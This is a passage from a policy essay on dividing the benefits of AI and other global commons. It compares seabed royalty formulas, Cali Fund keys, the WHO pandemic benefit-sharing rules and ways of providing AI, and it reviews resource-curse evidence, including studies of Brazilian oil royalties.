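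Squires and Lodge based the strength of the income adjustment on payments to the UN budget, which are higher for richer countries. They treated those payments as an income tax that requires an equal sacrifice from every country. On that assumption, the payments imply that governments value an extra dollar in inverse proportion to the income of the country receiving it.

Under this formula India would get 31% of all royalties. After the Authority's Finance Committee discussed the wide gaps between countries, Squires and Lodge produced two alternatives. One keeps the formula but adds a floor of 0.001%, the smallest share of the UN's budget that any country pays, and a ceiling of 16.31%, the largest share of the Authority's budget that any member pays. The other, the geometric mean, takes the square root of each country's score before converting the scores to percentages. Square roots shrink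 large numbers much more than small ones, so the shares move closer together.

The table uses the three formulas to divide $500 million. India has the largest share in the study, and Niue, a Pacific island with about 1,600 people, apparently has the smallest. The German figures are estimates that assume a population of 82 million and an income of $45,000 per person.

| Formula | India | Niue | Germany | Gini | Atkinson |
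|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $154 million (12 cents a person) | $19 (1 cent) | $0.3 million (0.4 cents) | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Floor and ceiling | $82 million (6 cents) | $5,600 ($3.50) | $0.4 million (0.5 cents) | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Geometric mean | $39 million (3 cents) | $13,600 ($8.50) | $1.8 million (2 cents) | 0.63 | 0.59 |

The last two columns measure inequality. The Gini coefficient is 0 if every state gets the same amount and close to 1 if a single state gets everything. The Atkinson index also runs from 0 to 1, but it estimates how much welfare is lost to inequality. A score of 0.95 means that 5% of the money, split equally among states, would produce as much welfare as the whole sum does under the original formula. Matching the welfare produced by the geometric mean would take 41% of the money, split equally. Squires and Lodge concluded that the geometric mean is the fairest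 of the three and does the most for global welfare.

That conclusion depends on counting each state as if it were one person. Under the geometric mean, each Niuean gets nearly 300 times as much as each Indian, and Germany gets about six times as much as it does under the original formula. The International Seabed Authority acknowledges on the page for its online calculator, *Equitable sharing of financial and other benefits from deep seabed mining*, that equal division among states is highly unequal among individuals. Equal division would also get a perfect score on both measures, although it ignores poverty. The measures therefore mostly reward a formula for coming close to equal shares per state.

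Another odd effect of the square root is that if a country split into four equal parts, each would get half of what the whole country used to get, so together they would receive about twice as much. Under the original formula, splitting would not change the total.

Squires and Lodge also tested a stronger income adjustment, which squares the income weight. More countries lost than gained, because the extra money went to a few very poor ones. They found that population affects the shares far more than income does. The legal scholar Klaas Willaert doubts that the formulas redistribute enough, because populous countries get large shares under all of them (Willaert (2023), in *Sharing is Caring*). Under the geometric mean, though, India's payment per person would be below the members' average, since it gets 7.8% of the money and has about a fifth of the members' people.

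### The Cali Fund and the origin of genetic data

Governments have named three criteria for dividing the Cali Fund among countries but have not decided how to combine them. *From global biodiversity commitments to local action* (Makowska-Curran, 2026) matches each to an idea of justice. Paying countries according to their biodiversity is efficient, because the money goes where there is most to conserve. Paying by the origin of genetic data repays the countries that supplied it. Paying by capacity needs helps the countries least able to fund conservation themselves.

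She first estimated who would pay, using the accounts of 21,690 companies in 100 countries that meet the fund's size and industry tests. The fund would receive $3.6 billion a year if all of them paid the lower of the two rates. She expects about $0.9 billion with realistic voluntary participation, which is optimistic given that the fund is still nearly empty. Information and AI companies would contribute a quarter of the full amount but only 11% of the realistic one, because she assumed that few of them would join. The 100 largest payers account for 28% of the full amount. The estimates exclude American companies because the United States has not joined the convention.

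She then divided the half of the money that does not go to Indigenous peoples and local communities among 191 countries. Dividing it by origin alone would give 47.8% to the UN's Western group, which includes Western Europe, Canada and Australia, and 6.4% to African states. Dividing it by need alone would give African states 41.2% and the Western group 2.5%. Dividing it by biodiversity alone would give African states 27.8%.

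The origin key sends so much money to rich countries because it depends on labelled data. Only 15% of the sequences in the main public databases carry a country label, and countries with well-funded laboratories supply most of those. Canada alone accounts for 29% of the labelled sequences. The key therefore measures a country's research capacity more than its natural wealth.

Counting labelled sequences on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase adds the same amount to a country's score, would change the result. Canada has about 440 times as many labelled sequences as the median country, but its logarithmic score is less than twice the median country's. The Western group's share would fall from 47.8% to 16%. Makowska-Curran thinks the logarithmic scale may be the more defensible measure of origin.

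Her measure of need can also make a country look poor because its population is small. The measure is 1 divided by a country's percentage share of the UN budget, which depends on the size of its economy as well as on income per head. Belize and 27 other countries pay the minimum of 0.001% and score 1,000. A much larger country that pays 0.01%, the maximum for the least developed countries, scores 100. By calculation from her summary figures, those 28 countries would receive about 65% of a fund divided by need alone.

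The weights in the key also determine whether 33 countries gain or lose overall. With equal weights for the three criteria, companies in African states would pay $7 million and African governments would receive $147 million. Canada would gain $2 million with equal weights and $131 million if origin were the only criterion, though the data probably understate what its companies owe.

### Adding or multiplying

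Governments also have to choose how to combine the criteria. They can add a country's scores, so that a high score on one criterion makes up for a low score on another, or multiply them, so that a very low score on any criterion pulls down the whole result. The Global Environment Facility, which funds environmental projects in developing countries, multiplies the scores.

Suppose, in the example of the three invented countries, that the AI fund gives equal weight to the income-adjusted key and the training-text key. The rich country gets 2.6% under the first and 89.8% under the second, so averaging the two gives it 46.2%. Under the multiplying method, the fund takes the square root of 2.6% × 89.8%, does the same for the other two countries, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The rich country then gets 32.6%. With the same weights and data, switching from averaging to multiplying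 raises the poor country's share from 53.6% to 67%, a gain of more than $1.3 billion a year.

Makowska-Curran found the same effect in the Cali criteria, but its size depended on how she scaled the scores.

| Equal weights for the three criteria | African states | Western group |
|---|---|---|
| Each country's share of the world total, added | 25.1% | 21.3% |
| Each country's share of the world total, multiplied | 35.3% | 8.0% |
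| Scores rescaled from 0 to 1, added | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| Scores rescaled from 0 to 1, multiplied | 35.5% | 7.6% |

In the first two rows, changing from adding to multiplying lowers the Western group's share by 13.3 percentage points, because rich countries have large shares of the genetic data but almost no score for need. In the last two rows, the same change lowers the group's share by only 1.9 points, because the rescaling has already removed most of its advantage.

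The rescaling gives the lowest country 0 and the highest 1 on each criterion. Canada is so far ahead on genetic data, the origin criterion, that nearly every other country scores close to 0, whereas many countries score well on biodiversity. By calculation from her summary figures, biodiversity supplies about 65% of all countries' points, need 32% and origin less than 3%. Governments could agree to weight the three criteria equally without noticing that origin would count for almost nothing.

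### Paying governments or paying people

A formula for dividing money among countries does not determine who receives it inside each country. Willaert points out that under the law of the sea convention, the Authority is meant to consider peoples who have not gained independence, but only states can be its members. The Authority could pay more to the states that govern such peoples, but it could not make sure the money reached those peoples.

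Formulas that use national averages also miss poor people in richer countries. Under the original seabed formula, each member of a poor family in Brazil counts as a Brazilian with an average income. A fund that paid people directly, as Alaska pays its residents, could base payments on each family's circumstances, though it would need reliable records and a cheap way to send money.

When the fund is small, it makes more sense to pay governments or pool the money than to pay individuals. If an AI fund divided $10 billion among everyone in the world, each person would get about $1.23, and a transfer fee of 25 cents would use up a fifth of it. If it paid only the poorest tenth of the world's people, each would get about $12. Equal shares per state would also be very hard to defend if the money went to individuals, because a resident of a small island state would visibly receive a thousand times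 as much as a resident of India.

### Who would choose the key

At the International Seabed Authority, the Finance Committee drafts the rules, the Council recommends them and the Assembly of all members approves them, according to the Authority's *A collective vision of a shared future*. The committee took up the question in 2018, and members have still not chosen a formula. In July 2026 the Council asked the committee to present all the options at its next session (International Seabed Authority, 2026). The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that Jamaica, Costa Rica, Brazil and Argentina were among the countries that wanted to keep other methods open alongside the proposed Common Heritage Fund.

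For an AI fund, the voting rule could largely decide the formula for dividing the money. The average country has about 43 million people, and roughly four in five countries have fewer. Those countries would get more if the fund gave every country an equal share than if it gave every person an equal share. If each country had one vote and voted in its own interest, they could outvote the countries where most people live. If votes depended on contributions, the host states would choose the formula.

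Makowska-Curran notes a similar conflict of interest in the Cali Fund, where the rich research economies have the most influence over its income and would gain most from a formula based on origin. Governments could reduce this problem by agreeing on principles first and leaving the calculations to independent experts. But the figures for Canada suggest that every finance ministry would calculate its country's share under any principle before agreeing to it.

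### Keys made for AI

An AI fund could also divide its money using a formula based on AI itself. No fund has tried this, so the likely effects are inferences from the figures for seabed royalties, genetic data and AI use.

An allocation key based on training data would probably repeat the origin problem, because African languages barely appear in the text collections. Counting the data logarithmically would give smaller language communities a larger share, but it would weaken the claim that the fund pays people for what they contributed.

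A formula based on AI use would treat payments as a return to the customers whose spending produces the profit. Paying by the number of users would give the Global North about 1.8 times as much per working-age person as the Global South, in line with the gap in use. Paying by the number of non-users would favour the South, but only by about 18%, because most people in both regions are non-users. It would also cut a country's payments as more of its people started using AI, so a government might have reason to underreport use.

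Dividing the money according to job losses would serve as compensation. For now, most of it would go to rich countries, where ChatGPT has displaced more work, according to the World Bank. Because the cause of a lost job is hard to trace, governments could also attribute losses to AI that it did not cause. Many workers in poor countries have no formal contract, so official figures may not record their job losses.

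Job losses might work better as a reason for extra payments than as the main basis for dividing the money. The International Seabed Authority's economic assistance fund is meant to work this way. An AI fund could likewise keep a reserve for countries with sudden job losses, such as one whose call centers close within a year, and divide the rest by population and income.

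## Sharing technology and products instead of money

Money from a shared fund helps a country only if it can buy what it needs. In the first months of a pandemic, rich countries may already have ordered every dose of vaccine, so a poor country with money would still have to wait. Some agreements therefore call for companies and governments to provide vaccines, seeds, samples, data, training, licences or equipment, which lawyers call non-monetary benefits.

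### When a product is worth more than cash

Suppose a company gives a country a million doses of a vaccine that it sells for $20 each. The company may call this a $20 million donation, but if each extra dose costs $4 to make and the factory has spare capacity, the gift costs the company $4 million. If the country could buy a similar vaccine elsewhere for $3 a dose, the donated doses are worth at most $3 million to it, and it would rather have the $4 million in cash. If nobody will sell the country a vaccine and people are dying, the doses could be worth far more than $20 million.

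Knowledge is often a good thing to share in kind because copying it costs so little. *The Nagoya Protocol and the Legal Structure of Global Biogenomic Research* (Rourke, Halabi and colleagues) gives the example of the Green Revolution, in which scientists from India, Mexico, the Philippines and the United States bred high-yield cereals after the Second World War and shared the seeds freely. By one estimate it cites, without this work developing countries would have produced almost 20% less food, and world food prices would have been 35% to 65% higher. It is hard to think of a cash transfer from the same period that did as much, even though the gains were uneven, because large farms adopted the new varieties faster than small ones, and heavier use of fertiliser and pesticide harmed local water.

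Products lose their value when recipients lack what they need to use them, such as refrigerators for vaccines. Donors may also give whatever they have left over. The WHO Pandemic Agreement, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database (2025), calls for donated products to have enough shelf life and come with the necessary supplies, presumably because earlier donations did not.

### The influenza framework

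The World Health Organization's Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework is the main working example of sharing in kind. Huvos (2026), in *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos*, calls it the only functioning global system of its type in public health.

The WHO's Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework grew out of a protest by Indonesia. Countries send influenza samples to a network of laboratories that the WHO coordinates, and companies use the viruses to make vaccines. Indonesia, which had many cases of H5N1 bird flu, stopped sending samples because it expected that it couldn't afford the vaccines. At the 2007 World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of the WHO's members, Indonesia led developing countries in demanding a new system, according to the People's Health Movement (2018). Members adopted the framework in 2011 after four years of often tense talks.

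Under the WHO's pandemic influenza framework, governments should quickly send samples from every human case of a new influenza virus that might cause a pandemic to the WHO's laboratory network. A country that sends a sample also consents to its transfer to others under standard contracts, so nobody has to negotiate over each sample, as a botanist must under the Nagoya Protocol. An electronic system tracks where the samples go.

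**Contracts.** A company or university outside the network must sign a contract with the WHO to receive the material. The WHO's standard version requires a maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs to choose at least two of six commitments:

- donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine production
- reserve at least 10% of that production for the WHO at affordable prices
- donate a set number of antiviral treatments
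- reserve a set number of antiviral treatments at affordable prices
- license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries on fair terms
- license its technology free of royalties

The two vaccine commitments apply in "real time", meaning the WHO gets its share as doses leave the factory. In the 2009 swine flu pandemic, donated vaccine came only after manufacturers had filled paying countries' orders.

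The contract gives companies considerable flexibility. The WHO may set the 10% anywhere between 5% and 20%. If a company makes 100 million doses and accepts the first two commitments at 10%, the WHO gets 10 million doses free and can buy another 10 million cheaply. At 5%, both amounts are halved. A company that chooses to reserve vaccine and grant paid licences donates nothing.

Companies that use the network also pay the WHO a total of $28 million a year. According to WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution*, staff identify the payers by sending a questionnaire to companies and institutions that work on influenza, including all recorded recipients of samples. Each company's payment depends on its sales of seasonal flu vaccine. If payments were strictly proportional, a company with a tenth of the sales would pay $2.8 million. The money funds laboratories and disease surveillance, a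 reserve for the next pandemic, and the office that runs the framework.

According to WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*, the WHO had collected $350 million and supported 86 countries by 2026. That is about $23 million a year since 2011, or twelve and a half years of full payments in fifteen years. The 22 countries that reported income under national access laws received about a quarter as much between them.

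AMSA International's *Six years after COVID-19's global alarm* (2026) reports that the WHO has signed more than 100 contracts, but only 19 are with manufacturers of pandemic products, eight of them signed in 2025. The others are presumably with universities and research laboratories. The manufacturers have promised more than 900 million vaccine doses, about 11% of expected production, plus up to 5 million courses of antivirals and 250,000 test kits. At two doses per person, the vaccine would cover 450 million people, less than a third of Africa's population.

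*Equity in the Pandemic Treaty* describes this vaccine as a virtual stockpile, which will exist only once a pandemic starts and factories begin production. The world has had no influenza pandemic since 2009, and the framework did not apply to COVID-19, so nobody knows whether companies would deliver on time. Governments might also block deliveries. Several restricted vaccine exports during COVID-19, and a company's contract with the WHO would not bind the country where its factory is located.

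### Why manufacturers pay

According to *Balancing Innovation and Equity*, the yearly payment is voluntary, but most manufacturers make it. The Cali Fund also relies on voluntary payments and has collected $7,085.

Much of the difference is probably due to how often companies need the network. Influenza mutates constantly, so the network's laboratories test more than 12 million samples a year and recommend which strains the next seasonal vaccine should contain. Vaccine manufacturers depend on that work every year, whereas a drug company can download a gene sequence once and never deal with the Cali Fund. The total companies pay is also fixed and modest, and the WHO does not have to prove that a particular virus led to a particular product. However, companies complain that the WHO gives too little weight to their comments on how to spend the money.

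Genetic data is again the weak point. The contracts cover biological materials, and the framework's definition of these leaves out genetic sequences, as *Navigating the policy landscape* explains. A company that can design a vaccine from a published sequence, as makers of mRNA vaccines can, may not need a sample or a contract. *Pathogen dematerialization and the ABS loophole* also reports doubts that the WHO has as much bargaining power as negotiators expected, though the eight contracts signed in 2025 suggest that it still has some.

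### The Pandemic Agreement

The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO members adopted in May 2025, would extend this approach to other dangerous pathogens. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of its production of vaccines, treatments and tests. It would donate at least 10% of its production, and the WHO could buy the rest of the 20% at affordable prices. Unlike under the influenza framework, manufacturers could not offer licences instead of donating products. The WHO would distribute the products according to health risk and need.

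Developing countries had won the fixed share of production they wanted before the final day of talks. The last dispute was over technology transfer, according to the Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2025). Some governments wanted it to be strictly voluntary, and others wanted stronger obligations. The final text promotes transfer "as mutually agreed", so a company can refuse, as companies mining the seabed have been able to do since governments dropped compulsory transfer in 1994. Voluntary transfer can still achieve something. A programme begun in 2021 to spread mRNA vaccine technology had a network of 16 manufacturers on four continents by October 2025, according to the Medicines Patent Pool (2025), which helps run it.

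The production shares do not yet bind anyone, because the agreement cannot take effect until governments finish an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing, which will set the terms for sharing samples and data. Governments missed their first deadline in May 2026 and moved it to May 2027. They were still aiming for that date after a round of talks that ended on November 13, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

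*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares two rival proposals. Under the Africa Group's "federated" model, countries or regions would keep their samples and raw data, and a company would have to accept binding obligations before using them. The European Union's "hybrid" model would connect existing laboratories and databases through common rules, with different conditions for different users. Both include binding contracts. The main questions are when a company's obligations begin and whether the annex should contain complete standard contracts or only minimum terms for the WHO to negotiate from.

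More than 80 countries submitted draft standard contracts in December 2025. The EU and other industrialised countries answered that full obligations from the earliest stage of research would slow the work, burden small companies and drive users to other sources. According to *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026), the EU's chief negotiator has called the demand a "transactional approach". Indonesia replied that it is not unusual to want to know what each side has committed to.

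Some negotiators doubt that withholding pathogens gives countries much power, because companies may get the sequences anyway. Pakistan's delegate disputed this, arguing that finding data somewhere is no substitute for lawful, timely and traceable access, and that countries will share faster if they can see what they get back (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

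Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, a briefing note for the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International, shares these doubts. Several countries may hold the same virus, and it may be impossible to prove that a company used one country's sample. Love proposes that governments impose the obligation when they authorise or buy a product, a step manufacturers cannot avoid. The difficulty, by inference, is that governments with the largest markets have the most power over manufacturers, and they would have to use it on behalf of other countries. A small country that delayed approval of a vaccine would mainly hurt its own people.

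Basic terms are also unsettled. In September governments were still negotiating the definition of a pathogen with pandemic potential (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*).

### Genetic resources from the high seas

A microbe from the middle of the Pacific has no country of origin that could consent to its use. The High Seas Treaty, formally the Agreement on Marine Biological Diversity of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction, took effect in January 2026 and requires notice instead of consent. Teams planning to collect genetic material must inform a public clearing-house, normally six months ahead, and receive an identifier that stays with the samples.

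Most of the duties to share are in kind. Under Article 14, governments must make sure users in their countries deposit samples and sequence data in public collections within three years of starting to use them, or as soon as they become available. The article also lists open scientific data, the transfer of marine technology, training and joint research as benefits.

The treaty requires money too, but at first from governments rather than companies. Each year, every developed country that has joined must pay a special fund an amount equal to half its contribution to the treaty's budget. These payments continue until the members decide how to share income from commercial use, which they can do by a three-quarters majority if they fail to reach consensus. The treaty suggests milestone payments, a percentage of product sales, or a periodic fee based on a country's overall level of activity.

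A default payment would be useful for any new fund. The Seabed Authority has spent decades on rules for sharing money it does not have, whereas the High Seas Treaty requires some payments while countries are still negotiating. But a small default might make rich countries comfortable with delay.

Humphries (2026), in *Just and enduring benefit sharing*, notes that members still have to make key decisions about how the system will work. Research on marine organisms seldom leads directly from a sample to a product, and a discovery in one field may lead to a product in another decades later. Humphries therefore wants members to put less effort into regulating samples and data and more into building lasting relationships between the people involved. This proposal suits shared research and training better than royalty collection.

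### Four ways to provide AI

AI companies and host states could likewise provide AI itself instead of money. Users can pay for access, or a donor can subsidise it. Developers in poorer countries can also receive computing power, either as time on a foreign cloud service or as chips in their own country. Another option is to release open-weight models. The comparisons in the table are inferred from how each option works, because no programme has tested them side by side.

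| Method | Who bears the cost | What people need to use it | Can the provider withdraw it? | Risk of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid access | Users | Electricity, internet, money and basic skills | Yes, immediately | Lower, because the provider can watch for abuse and close accounts |
| Subsidised access | Donor or AI company | Electricity, internet and basic skills | Yes, immediately | Same as paid access |
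| Computing power: cloud | Donor or cloud company | Reliable internet and skilled developers | Yes, immediately | Moderate, because the provider knows its customers but may not see what they build |
| Computing power: local chips | Donor, and the recipient for power and upkeep | Steady electricity, cooling and engineers | Not easily, but it can refuse repairs and new chips | Higher, because the provider cannot easily see how people use them |
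| Open-weight models | Developer, through lost sales, and users for hardware | Electricity, a suitable device and some technical skill, but not always internet | No, but it can stop releasing new ones | Highest, because users can remove the safeguards |

Like donated vaccines, subsidised accounts may have a list price far above what they cost to provide. A million accounts at $20 a month have a list price of $240 million a year, but if the company spends $5 a month to serve each one, they cost it $60 million. The gap narrows when computing power is short, because the company then also loses revenue from the paying customers it has to turn away.

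A rule like the WHO's real-time share could protect poorer users during a shortage. An AI company would promise a fixed part of its computing capacity in advance, whatever others offered to pay. A tenth of Anthropic's sales at its current run rate would be worth about $8.1 billion a year, or roughly a dollar for each person in the world. Like the vaccine promise, this one would cost the company most during a shortage, when recipients had the greatest need.

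A nurse whose clinic has no power would benefit more from a solar panel than from a free account with an AI service. Dennis and colleagues recommend that donors start immediately with basic digital infrastructure and AI applications for development goals, because both are promising and carry little risk.

Local chips give a country more independence than accounts do, but they also require more from the country. At an assumed $40,000 each, a thousand chips would cost $40 million, not counting the building. If each chip used 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, the site would need 1.5 megawatts day and night. It could run existing models and adapt them to a language such as Amharic, but it would be far too small to train a frontier model. The chips would also be out of date within a few years.

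Open-weight models are the hardest form of AI access to take away. A small one can run on a laptop or a good phone, so a health worker could use it in a village with no signal as long as she could charge the device. The drawback is that nobody can recall a dangerous model once it has been released.

A state without an AI industry also needs some way to make companies provide any of this. Flu vaccine makers need new virus samples every year, but AI companies need much less from Ethiopia. Love's suggestion for vaccines may carry over better, though this too is an inference. A government could buy AI for its ministries only from companies that also reserved capacity for its clinics and schools. This condition might anger the US government less than a tax would, because every buyer sets terms. A country that buys only a small amount of AI would not gain much this way, so several African governments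 would probably have to buy together.

### Chinese open-weight models

Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now publish the strongest open-weight models, and developers in both rich and poor countries build on them. An Ethiopian hospital can download one, run it on its own server and keep its patients' records in the building. The hospital needs no treaty or donor to do this, and the developer cannot cut off its access.

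This weakens the case for a scheme that buys ordinary AI access for poorer countries. If open models trail the best closed ones by six or seven months in most skills, as they do in cybersecurity, donors would mainly be paying for people to get those skills a few months earlier. Suppose a million people each used a million tokens a month of an open model that a cloud company could run for $2 per million tokens. That would cost $24 million a year, a tenth of the price of the $20-a-month accounts. The money saved could go to electricity, connections, training and better data in local languages, which a free model doesn't provide.

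Being a few months behind can still matter. If attackers use the newest models to find flaws in hospital software, defenders with older models are at a disadvantage. Chinese models also tend to avoid or slant answers on subjects sensitive to the Chinese government, which matters more in a school than in an accounts office. Free models also don't give a country any share of AI profits.

Open models also change what host states can ask for in return. An offer of American AI in exchange for accepting safety rules is worth less to a country that can download something nearly as good. Love similarly argues that controlling one source of a pathogen gives little power when there are others. For the same reason, refusing subsidised access to an older model would do little to prevent misuse, so restrictions make most sense for abilities that no open model yet has.

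Competition between the two host states might bring poorer countries better offers than a treaty would. But no agreement obliges Chinese companies to keep publishing their models, and a company that took the lead would have more reason to start charging.

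## Whether windfall income harms the countries that receive it

Most proposals for sharing AI's gains would pay too little to change a country's economy or politics, but a few would pay a lot. The Global Justice Fund, for example, would give sub-Saharan Africa an average of 8.8% of its output a year over this century. A payment that large might cause the resource curse, as oil and mineral income seems to have done in some countries. Economists disagree about how common the curse is and what causes it.

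### How extra income can do harm

A windfall can raise the value of a country's currency, which hurts its other exporters. Suppose an Ethiopian factory spends 1,000 birr to make each shirt and sells it abroad for $10. If a dollar buys 110 birr, the factory receives 1,100 birr and earns a profit of 100 birr. The government then receives a large income in dollars and exchanges it for birr to pay nurses and builders. The extra demand for birr pushes the dollar down to 95 birr, and the factory loses 50 birr on every shirt. Economists call this Dutch disease, after the trouble that Dutch manufacturers had when the Netherlands began exporting natural gas.

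The factory's workers may find jobs as builders, so the country may lose nothing. Sachs and Warner (1997) explain in *Natural Resource Abundance and Economic Growth* that the harm depends on whether manufacturing has benefits that other work lacks. Factories may develop skills that spread to other firms, or give young people a reason to stay in school. If so, the country loses future growth as well as the factory's output. Sachs and Warner admit that the evidence for such benefits is somewhat speculative.

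Income from raw materials is also unstable, because their prices swing more than most. In the 1970s and 1980s, price forecasts were too optimistic, and governments built expensive projects that made no sense once prices fell. AI payments could be even less stable. Under the Windfall Clause's illustrative brackets, a 40% fall in a company's profit, from $2 trillion to $1.2 trillion, would cut its payment by 94%.

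Windfall income also gives people a reason to fight over it. Sachs and Warner describe a theory in which a windfall sets off a "feeding frenzy", and rival factions use up money that should have paid for public services. In other theories, the rivalry leads to civil war. Rebels could not capture an AI payment the way they can capture a diamond mine, but the payment would make control of the government more valuable.

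A government with a large outside income can keep taxes low, and people who pay little tax may demand less in return. The economist Hossein Mahdavy made this argument about Iran in 1970. According to Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, he observed that oil income let governments bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents without taxing their citizens. Political scientists call a country that depends on such income, or rent, a rentier state.

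### Growth

Sachs and Warner's study did much to make the resource curse a standard idea in economics. They compared each country's exports of farm products, minerals and fuels in 1970, as a share of national output, with its growth over the next twenty years. A country whose share was 16 percentage points higher typically grew 1.51 percentage points a year more slowly, or 0.62 points on their lowest estimate. Over twenty years, that would leave its economy about 26% smaller than it would otherwise have been, or 12% smaller on the lowest estimate. Removing the oil exporters from the sample hardly changed the result.

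The weakness of this method is that a country's dependence on raw materials may result from slow growth. Suppose two countries each export $1 billion of copper. If war has kept one country's output at $5 billion while the other's has reached $50 billion, copper makes up 20% of output in the first and 2% in the second. Copper would appear to have slowed the first country's growth, although the war was the cause. Sachs and Warner checked for this by taking account of growth in the 1960s, and their estimate held up. But no such check can account for every difference between countries.

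Later studies disagree. *Natural Resources and Economic Growth* (Havranek, Horvath and Zeynalov, 2016) combined 605 estimates from 43 studies. About 40% found that resources slowed growth, 40% found no effect and 20% found that resources helped. After correcting for differences in method and for less striking results that may have gone unpublished, the paper found only weak support for a resource curse. An earlier working paper version with a smaller sample (Havranek, Horvath and Zeynalov, 2015) found that good institutions make a curse less likely, and that oil is less harmful to growth than diamonds or precious metals.

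*The Paradox of Plenty*, a larger review of 69 studies and 1,419 estimates, found a mild resource curse, and only in developing countries. That is some reason for caution, since AI payments would mostly go to these countries.

### Democracy

The political scientist Michael Ross argued in 2001 that oil income helps authoritarian rulers stay in power, because they can cut taxes and spend more on rewarding supporters. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) objected that earlier studies compared countries that differed in many other ways. They instead compared each country with itself over time, using data that go back to 1800, and found no tendency for oil or minerals to weaken democracy. Of 53 countries that relied on resources, only eight seemed to become less democratic as resource income rose.

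Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, used the same data and reached a different conclusion. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better terms on the companies. By one estimate they cite, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Andersen and Ross argue that oil could hardly strengthen dictators before they received the money.

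Andersen and Ross counted how often dictatorships became democracies. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with at least $100 of oil per person a year became democracies at almost the same rate as the rest. After 1980, those with less oil were more than twice as likely to do so. With a cut-off of $500 per person, the difference was fivefold.

They also criticised Haber and Menaldo for concluding that oil did no harm because most oil countries became more democratic over time. Countries without oil became democratic much faster after the 1970s, so oil may still have slowed democratisation in the countries that had it.

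The effect is modest, though. Andersen and Ross estimate that an extra $2,618 of oil per person lowers a country's democracy score by 1 to 4.7 points out of 100 over five years, depending on when they date the change. They also say they cannot prove that nationalisation was the cause, because the records are too unreliable.

Smith and Waldner argue that the political curse is mostly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Indonesia and Mexico became democracies despite producing a lot of oil. Six of the eleven countries that Andersen and Ross list as producing at least $500 of oil per person in 1970 are Arabian monarchies, so much of the strongest evidence may come from one unusual region. But Andersen and Ross's point about who receives the money matters for AI whichever side is right, because a payment from an AI fund to a government would be outside income under government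 control from the start.

### Brazilian towns that receive money for nothing

Most studies of oil states cannot separate the effects of the money from those of the wells, the jobs and the foreign companies. Two studies of Brazil come closer to isolating the effects of the money.

The first study, *Do oil windfalls improve living standards?* (Caselli and Michaels, 2013), examined royalties from offshore oil in Brazil. Petrobras, the state-controlled oil company, pumps the oil from rigs far out at sea, and the law gives some of the royalties to local governments on the facing coast. Those places do almost nothing to earn the money, and the rigs have little effect on other local business. The study compared 31 coastal areas that had offshore oil with 156 that had no oil. After adjusting for geography, the two groups had similar schooling and housing before the discoveries.

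Local governments reported spending the money on public services. The table shows how much of each extra real (100 centavos) of oil income they reported spending on each service, and what changed for residents.

| Service | Reported spending | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Housing and urban services | 18 centavos | More homes had rubbish collection, but a larger share of people lived in slums |
| Education | 14 centavos | No clear change in 2000, but more teachers and classrooms by 2005 |
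| Transport | 13 centavos | Slightly fewer paved roads |
| Health | 10 centavos | No clear change in hospitals or clinics |
| Payments to households | 5 centavos | No increase |

Average household income did not clearly rise either. In the poorest fifth of households, income per person rose by about 10 centavos for each real per resident that the local government received. It would have risen by a full real if the government had handed the money out equally.

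Caselli and Michaels think that officials stole much of the missing money or used it to buy votes, although their evidence is circumstantial. In 2008 prosecutors accused officials in Campos dos Goytacazes, the largest oil producer, of diverting the equivalent of $140 million. Residents may not have known how much oil money the city received. In a 2004 survey there, 66% underestimated the city's monthly oil income and 15% overestimated it.

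Money from other sources seemed to do more for schooling, health and incomes, though not for housing. In the magazine CentrePiece (2009), Caselli and Michaels suggest that royalties are more "stealable" because residents know less about them, or because people mind less when officials steal money that did not come from taxes. Their results depend heavily on a few places with a lot of oil, and without the two richest areas the estimates are similar but much less certain.

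The other study, *The Political Resource Curse* (Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues, 2012), looked at ordinary government grants. Brazil's main federal grant to towns rises in steps with population. One step is at 10,189 people, so a town of 10,200 is entitled to more than a neighbour of 10,100. The study compared towns just above and just below a step. These towns are otherwise alike, so any difference in how they are run probably comes from the money. The federal government also picks towns by lottery and audits their accounts, and the study used these audits, rather than rumour, to measure corruption.

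A 10% larger grant raised the share of towns with some corruption by 4.7 percentage points, and the share with serious violations by 7.3 points. Both were already common, at roughly 78% and 46% of towns, as calculated from the reported figures. The extra money also lowered the share of mayoral challengers with a college degree by 2.7 points and raised the sitting mayor's chance of re-election by 4 points.

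Brollo and colleagues explain this with a model in which voters can see public services but not theft. If a mayor steals $1 million from a budget of $20 million, services shrink by 5%, and voters may conclude that the mayor is incompetent. If the budget is $40 million, the same theft shrinks services by only 2.5%. Mayors therefore steal more when budgets are larger. The chance to steal also attracts worse candidates, which helps the sitting mayor win re-election.

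Corruption can rise while residents still benefit. An earlier study by Stephan Litschig, which Brollo and colleagues cite, found that larger grants from the same programme in the 1980s increased spending on schools and improved literacy. Studies of Brazilian towns also cannot reveal every risk to a whole country. Towns do not have their own currencies, and Caselli and Michaels point out that their study could not test for Dutch disease caused by the exchange rate, or for civil war.

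### Foreign aid

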